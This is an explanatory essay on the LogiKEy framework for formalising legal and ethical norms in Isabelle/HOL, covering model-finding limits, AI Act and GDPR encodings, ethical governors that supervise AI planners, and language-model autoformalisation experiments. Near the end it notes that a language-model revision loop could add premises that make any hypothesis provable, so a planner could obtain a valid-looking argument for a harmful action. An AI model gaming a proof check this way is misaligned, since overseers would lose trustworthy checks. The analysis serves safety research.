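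Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had used this procedure on the philosopher E. J. Lowe's argument for God's existence, adjusting the meanings of "necessary being" and "concrete being" until Isabelle could verify it. Benzmüller and colleagues hope to automate more of the search for suitable readings. Language models can now also draft formalisations, but people still have to judge whether a draft captures the intended meaning.

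The procedure helps eliminate bad readings. If a proposed definition of "strictly necessary" makes two articles contradict each other, the team has a reason to drop it. But the interpreters of Lowe's argument could aim for a valid argument, as a charitable reading should, and interpreters of a statute have no such target. Several readings of "strictly necessary" may be consistent with the whole Act, and a court may choose one for reasons that no formula contains. The procedure also needs a well-staffed team for every law, so it organises the work of formalisation more than it reduces it.

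### When Nitpick finds no model

The tools worked well on the simplest samples. SDL could represent the chosen parts of Article 5, and Carmo and Jones's logic could represent both these and the selected contrary-to-duty cases. Nitpick showed that the rules were consistent, and it refuted false conclusions, including a duty to kill everyone. But these were easy problems. The duty to inform the authorities follows in one step from the breach and the rule about breaches.

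The first difficulty was formalising agency. Lawniczak and Benzmüller embedded a temporal logic by Kees van Berkel and Tim Lyon, which represents both what agents do and what they ought to do. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms from the embedding, but Nitpick found no model. Lawniczak and Benzmüller conclude that the logic presumably has only infinite models.

The conditions in their appendix allow only infinite models, and Nitpick looks only for finite ones. Under these conditions, every world has a later world, "later than" is transitive, and no world is later than itself. In a finite model, somebody who kept moving to a later world would eventually return to one they had already visited. By transitivity, that world would be later than itself, which is impossible.

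This affects refutation as well as the consistency check. Nitpick refutes a claim by finding a model in which the claim fails, so it cannot refute anything in this logic. A person could define an infinite model by hand and have Isabelle verify it, but that would be too slow for a governor. Letting time end would allow finite models, but it would also change the logic. Benzmüller and colleagues reported in 2020 that Meder had encountered the same obstacle with another temporal logic of agency in a 2018 master's thesis.

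Lawniczak and Benzmüller then added agents to Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways. One version has a separate obligation operator for each type of agent, such as providers and importers. It handles contrary-to-duty cases, and Nitpick finds models with up to two worlds. The other has a single operator that takes the agent as an input, so users can state duties for subgroups of agents. It is more flexible but has difficulty with contrary-to-duty cases, and Nitpick finds no model with more than one world. Both versions assume only that whatever an agent sees to is true. They would therefore allow a model in which each agent sees to everything that is true, including what other agents did.

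A one-world model is of little use for law because it cannot represent a breach. Carmo and Jones's logic does not allow impossible obligations, and anything false in a model's only world is impossible, so every obligation in the model is fulfilled. To represent a breach, the model needs at least one more world, in which the agent complies.

Adding worlds quickly enlarges the search. An accessibility relation on n worlds either includes or excludes each of the n² ordered pairs, so there are 2^(n²) possible relations, or 512 for three worlds and 33,554,432 for five. The number of possibilities grows much faster in Carmo and Jones's logic, which specifies which sets of worlds are obligatory relative to each set of worlds. There are 2^(4ⁿ) such specifications, or 65,536 for two worlds and about 18 billion billion for three. The versions with agents also need a specification for each agent.

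Nitpick translates the problem for a SAT solver, a program for propositional logic that can rule out many of these possibilities at once instead of trying them one by one. The numbers therefore measure the size of the search space and do not predict the running time, but they help to explain why a search can fail even when a model exists.

The second version with agents appears to be such a case. A two-world model is easy to construct by hand. Each world's only alternative is itself, "a sees to it that F" just means F, and nothing is obligatory. Carmo and Jones's conditions all hold, because they only restrict obligations that exist. Nitpick did not find this model in the 100 seconds it had in the test. The model shows that the operators are consistent, but showing the same for the Act's rules would require a model that contains duties and breaches.

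### Why a time-out is not a "no"

Provers have a similar limitation because HOL is undecidable. A thorough enough search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may never end if none does, so a time-out does not show whether there is a proof.

The GDPR example in system E shows how the tools can complement each other. When Benzmüller and colleagues asked the provers to derive a contradiction from the rules, the provers ran out of time. That left open whether the rules were consistent, but Nitpick showed that they were by finding a model. Nitpick cannot do this in the temporal logic of agency, so a time-out there leaves the question unanswered.

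When that happens, a governor could block every action that it cannot prove to be permitted, but it might then block the withdrawal of a dangerous system, which Article 20 requires immediately. It could instead allow every action that it cannot prove to be forbidden, but then a hard enough question would disable the check. It could also ask a person, which is the safest of the three options when there is time.

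### Three replies

Benzmüller and colleagues reply mainly that many problems stay decidable after the embedding. For example, the modal formula □(p ∧ q), which means that p and q hold at all accessible worlds, becomes ∀w ∀v (¬R w v ∨ (p v ∧ q v)). This formula belongs to the guarded fragment, a part of first-order logic in which an algorithm can always decide validity. The propositional form of System E is also decidable.

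Some logics embedded in higher-order logic (HOL) are decidable, so HOL's undecidability does not make every embedded problem hopeless. This is less helpful for the AI Act, because formalising it requires "all" and "some" together with time, agency and belief. Even a decidable problem can take a long time to solve.

They also expect provers to keep improving, which is a strong reply for proofs. But a faster finite model finder still cannot find an infinite model, so finding one would require a tool that works differently.

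The most surprising reply rests on Boolos's inference, where a more expressive logic makes the proof shorter. The inference concerns a function f on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, where s means "the next number":

- f(n, 1) = s1
- f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)
- f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))

The function grows extremely fast. f(4, 3) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. Two more premises are that 1 has some property D and that if x has D, so does sx. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

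A first-order prover can in effect only count up from 1 one step at a time, and f(5, 5) is too large for any computer to reach this way. In HOL, one can define a property as inductive if 1 has it and sx has it whenever x does. One can then show, without counting, that f(5, 5) has every inductive property. Since D is inductive, f(5, 5) has D. In Benzmüller and colleagues' 2026 example, the one definition a person has to supply is that of "inductive", and the provers work out the remaining lemmas.

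This refutes the general assumption that expressive power always makes automation harder. It is less clear whether this helps with law. The failures among the AI Act samples came from missing models, which shorter proofs would not supply. A governor would also have to find the helpful definition by itself.

### Comparisons with other tools

No published study appears to run LogiKEy and a rule-based compliance checker on the same norms. Rule-based checkers apply rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. Many are guaranteed to finish, and they can handle exceptions by letting one rule override another. That would suit much of the AI Act, including the exceptions that Lawniczak and Benzmüller have not yet encoded. LogiKEy offers more expressive formulas and a choice of logics. Benzmüller and colleagues claim these advantages over an existing reasoner for exceptions, which is propositional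 and does not let users switch easily between logics. Their comparison is fair, but it covers features, not speed or accuracy.

In 2020 LogiKEy's developers could not test their provers for dyadic deontic logic against competitors, because they knew of no other prover that handled such logics with quantifiers ("all" and "some"). They cite an independent study that favoured Leo-III, a higher-order logic prover that Benzmüller helped to develop, for the range of logics it supports. That study used problems in classical first-order and higher-order logic and left out deontic logic.

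## Connecting the reasoner to sensors and language models

A governor with correct rules and a fast prover would still need facts about the situation it judges. In the GDPR and AI Act experiments, a person typed those facts in. All logic-based machine ethics has this problem, and LogiKEy's developers leave most of it for future research. Language models might help by turning ordinary text into formulas, but they make mistakes.

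### How the governor works

The idea of an ethical governor is older than LogiKEy. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) traces it to Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech, who designed a separate module to supervise the targeting systems of autonomous weapons.

In LogiKEy's version, the planner and the governor share a store of data and background knowledge. If a smart home's planner proposed to delete Peter's record, a check could run as follows:

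1. The planner sends the proposal to the governor instead of carrying it out.
2. The governor turns the proposal into a formula and collects the relevant facts, such as that the controller processed the data unlawfully.
3. The provers work out whether the norms and facts allow the deletion.
4. The governor accepts or rejects the proposal and gives its reasons. If it has a proof that the norms forbid the action, the norms used in the proof are the reasons.

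Benzmüller and colleagues would ideally give the planner some ethical competence of its own, so that the governor is a second safeguard. Their instructions for building a governor are brief. Developers should choose an application, take a governor architecture from other research, load the formalised norms, and test offline whether the governor answers correctly and fast enough before trying it in practice.

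The 2020 paper concludes from the GDPR example that a machine can reason about violations "at run-time". That conclusion is fair for step 3 with three rules, but a person had already done step 2, and no planner depended on the answer.

### Where the facts come from

In the GDPR files, the breach is one line labelled "Situation", which states that the controller did not process record d1 lawfully. The 2020 paper's diagram of a smart home includes a box for sensors, but the text assumes a description of the situation and does not explain how a camera, a microphone or a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) would produce one.

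No sensor can detect unlawfulness directly. Under the GDPR, processing personal data requires one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent, a contract or a legal obligation. To show that none applies, the governor would need records of what the person agreed to, and sometimes a legal judgement about whether the controller's interests outweigh the person's.

Some theories of norms distinguish brute facts from institutional facts, which depend on rules about what counts as what. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, describe a moral advisor called Jiminy that uses such rules. Given the brute fact that a manufacturer is registered in Norway, for example, Jiminy derives the institutional fact that the manufacturer is a business there. A LogiKEy theory could include similar rules, which would close part of the gap.

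In the main example from Pardo and colleagues, a smart speaker collects data in a home and finds a threat. They give "whether an utterance is a threat" as an example of an institutional fact, but their formalisation enters "finds a threat" directly, with no rule to derive it. This fact triggers the household's norm to report threats and also places the law's norms above the household's. The advisor concludes that the speaker ought to report the threat. If the speaker had mistaken a crime film for a threat, the reasoning would still be valid but the conclusion would be wrong.

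Small error rates also add up. Suppose a verdict depends on five facts, and the system gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all five right with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so roughly one verdict in ten would rest on a false premise. With twenty facts, the probability falls to about 67%. The system would need to get each fact right about 99.8% of the time to get all five right 99% of the time.

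These numbers are only an illustration. Real errors often occur together, for instance when a camera lens is dirty, and a false premise does not always change the verdict. But the provers cannot correct such errors, because a proof from a false premise can still be valid. A consistency check detects a false premise only if that premise contradicts something else in the system.

Other governors include a component for this task. Arkin and a colleague later adapted the design to healthcare, where it monitors conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, an "evidential reasoner" assesses the situation from cues such as raised voices and expresses its assessment in logical form. A rule-based system then applies the norms. LogiKEy would need a similar component, which would still have to distinguish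 a quarrel from a conversation in which someone speaks loudly because the other person is hard of hearing.

An alternative is to keep the uncertainty in the decision. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, combine a learned model with a probabilistic estimate of ethical risk to supervise a robot arm. The governor uses a threshold to decide when to override the arm. This suits uncertain evidence better than a premise that must be true or false. However, it places part of the ethical judgement in a learned model, where a lawyer cannot dispute it line by line. A LogiKEy governor could instead accept a fact once a classifier reached a set level of confidence, say 95%, but somebody would have to justify that level.

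Benzmüller and colleagues reply that the details of the architecture do not matter for the aims of their 2020 paper. That is reasonable for a paper about formalising norms, but it means the paper offers no evidence that a LogiKEy governor would judge real situations correctly.

### Deployment and a rival design

The main LogiKEy publications up to late 2026 do not describe a governor in use, though an unpublished or little-known one may exist. The 2026 teaching chapter lists applications of the method but mentions no governor. Its examples are all formalisations, covering value-oriented legal reasoning, epistemic rights and mental privacy.

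Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a comparable design in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, using a therapy assistant that runs on a language model. A moral module works with explicit reasons and passes its results to the module that makes decisions, and a guard enforces those results. The design is meant to let the people affected understand, contest and refine the assistant's behaviour, which is close to LogiKEy's reason for keeping norms outside the machine.

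GRACE differs from LogiKEy's 2020 design in two useful ways. Its moral module informs the agent before it decides, whereas LogiKEy's governor checks a finished proposal. GRACE also supports statistical guarantees alongside formal verification, which suits an agent that behaves well most of the time but not always. A demonstration on one assistant is far from a deployment, but it does connect explicit norms to a learned system.

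Van der Torre's own plans give LogiKEy a more limited role. He, Pardo and Yu propose a platform that connects a chatbot to a logic engine for experiments with users. The engine would use deontic answer set programming, a rule-based method that can handle exceptions, while LogiKEy would be used to test reasoners and theories. This division is sensible given the time-outs in the AI Act study. A team could use LogiKEy to find faults in a set of norms without time pressure, then give the corrected norms to a faster program.

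### The developers' proposals for language models

In the 2020 design, the planner could be a language model. Translating the model's proposal into a formula may be easy if it is an instruction to delete a file, but if it is a paragraph of medical advice, the governor must first determine what the paragraph recommends.

Benzmüller has since worked on systems that combine logic with neural methods. He and Paul Sigloch propose one for checking language models' outputs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026). Their system uses logical reasoning to check the inputs and a neural component to analyse meaning. The two checks complement each other because logic can give firm guarantees only about what somebody has formalised.

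Another proposal is autoformalisation, in which a language model translates ordinary language into formal logic. In their 2026 teaching chapter, Benzmüller and colleagues report that language models now produce serviceable first drafts of formalisations. Students then test each draft with Sledgehammer and Nitpick, but must still judge its meaning themselves.

The same chapter mentions theorem provers "wrapped as agents", that is, packaged so that AI systems can work with them. Students at Bamberg learn about this in a course on AI infrastructure, which the university pairs with a logic course. In the position paper *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller and colleagues write that generative AI may one day help adapt large formal libraries to other logics. They expect LogiKEy to make such adaptations more transparent because it makes the link between each logic and its host explicit.

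These proposals could greatly reduce the work of writing formulas by hand, but they do less to ensure that the formulas are right. Nitpick found a model of the AI Act encoding in which importers had to sell every conforming system, and it would have found the same model if a language model had written that rule.

### An experiment with four logics

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, published in January 2026 by Ali Farjami, Luca Redondi and Marco Valentino, is the most direct test of language models with LogiKEy. NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether a statement in ordinary language follows from others. Benzmüller did not co-write the paper, but Farjami helped to build several of LogiKEy's deontic embeddings.

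Each case has premises, a hypothesis, and an explanation meant to connect them. In one case, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises also include the principles that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that one ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal is not an autonomous decision, so it no longer counts against treatment, and the benefit to the patient remains.

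An explanation is valid in this experiment if the hypothesis follows logically from the premises and the explanation together. The system tests this in a loop of four stages:

1. **Autoformalisation:** the language model translates the case into the chosen logic and sketches a proof.
2. **Checking:** the system checks that Isabelle can read the formulas and that the premises and explanation do not contradict each other.
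3. **Proving:** Isabelle tries to derive the hypothesis.
4. **Revision:** if the proof fails, the language model receives the failed step and rewrites the explanation. The loop then starts again, with up to three revisions.

Of the 103 cases, 47 concern bioethics, including 13 on euthanasia. The others cover classical logic (5), common sense (10), default assumptions (17), and notions such as necessity, obligation and permission (24). Farjami and his colleagues ran all the cases in four logics with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1.

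| Logic | Model | All cases solved | Bioethics cases solved | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | GPT-4o | 39.8% | 12.8% | 2.9% |
| First-order logic | DeepSeek | 42.7% | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| KD | GPT-4o | 77.7% | 76.6% | 1.9% |
| KD | DeepSeek | 76.7% | 68.1% | 7.8% |
| System E | GPT-4o | 51.5% | 38.3% | 12.6% |
| System E | DeepSeek | 60.2% | 53.2% | 16.5% |
| Carmo and Jones | GPT-4o | 74.8% | 83.0% | 5.8% |
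| Carmo and Jones | DeepSeek | 61.2% | 66.0% | 19.4% |

GPT-4o with KD had the best overall result, solving 80 cases (77.67%). With Carmo and Jones's logic, the same model solved 77, and it did better on bioethics, with 39 cases to KD's 36. KD's lead came mainly from the 24 cases about necessity, obligation and permission, where it solved 22 and Carmo and Jones's logic solved 15. Many of these cases depend on simple relations that KD expresses directly, such as the one between "obligatory" and "not permitted to omit".

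First-order logic worked best for common sense but solved very few of the bioethics cases. With both models, the two dyadic logics produced more syntax errors than KD because their formulas are harder to write correctly. These results support LogiKEy's claim that the best logic depends on the task. They also show that a shared framework is useful in practice, since the same pipeline could run with each logic.

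Successful cases took an average of about 50 to 109 seconds to solve, depending on the model and the logic. That is fast for drafting a formalisation but too slow for a governor that must check a car's next manoeuvre.

### What the success rate measures

The success rate measures how often the system reached an explanation from which Isabelle could prove the hypothesis, not how often the explanation was true or morally sound. For any premises p and hypothesis h, adding the sentence "if p, then h" makes h provable. If p and h are consistent with each other, the new sentence also passes the consistency check.

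The fever case shows how a revision can add a moral premise. Only Carmo and Jones's logic yielded a valid explanation in this case. First-order logic and KD represented "is a reason for" without any built-in connection to what one ought to do, and the revisions in system E ended with the same problem. In Carmo and Jones's logic, GPT-4o expressed the competing reasons as conditional obligations. It then added the premise that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous.

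Many doctors would accept that premise, perhaps with exceptions for patients who had stated their wishes earlier. But it settles the conflict that the explanation was supposed to resolve, and the loop added it to complete the proof. Farjami and colleagues state that they make no claim about how anyone should judge the cases. That is a fair limit on their study, but it means that 77.67% cannot be read as a rate of correct moral judgements.

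A stronger test would also give the system hypotheses that it ought to reject. In the fever case, the opposite hypothesis is that one ought not to give the treatment. A language model might make that provable too, by adding the premise that a refusal binds the doctor even when the patient is confused. The published results include no such control, so they do not show how often the loop would justify a wrong answer. This matters for a governor because a planner could propose a harmful action and receive a valid argument for it.

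None of the dataset's categories is specifically about broken duties, which helps explain why KD scored high despite producing a contradiction from the breach in the GDPR example. In the fever case, the model also wrote "this fact is a reason for that action" as a single unanalysed proposition in KD, so competing reasons did not become competing obligations, which KD cannot represent consistently.

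The published KD template would handle breaches of duty badly. It enters each sentence of an explanation as an axiom and defines validity only as truth in every world. Whatever is true in every world is also true in every ideal world, so each sentence becomes obligatory. From "the patient is not competent", KD would derive that the patient ought not to be competent. An explanation that stated both a duty and its breach would be contradictory, because the duty would have to be both fulfilled and breached in every ideal world.

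The language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, are also several generations behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer syntax errors. Newer work on legal text often uses Prolog, a programming language for reasoning from facts and rules. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, cites a 2026 study by Jurayj and colleagues in which combining language models with Prolog improved reasoning about statutes. This is encouraging for legal autoformalisation, but Prolog has no built-in operator for obligation, so the result does not apply directly to LogiKEy's deontic logics.

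*DeonticBench* also provides a reference Prolog program for every case. Researchers can compare a model's translation with the reference and may find errors that a successful run would not reveal. A similar collection for LogiKEy would test autoformalisation better than provability alone. Experts would still have to write the reference formulas and agree on their content.

Proof-writing has advanced much further. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, written in the proof language Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians already agreed on how to state the hypothesis, so a checked proof could settle it. Lawyers have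 no agreed formula for "strictly necessary" in the AI Act, and a checked proof about the wrong formula would not settle what the Act requires.
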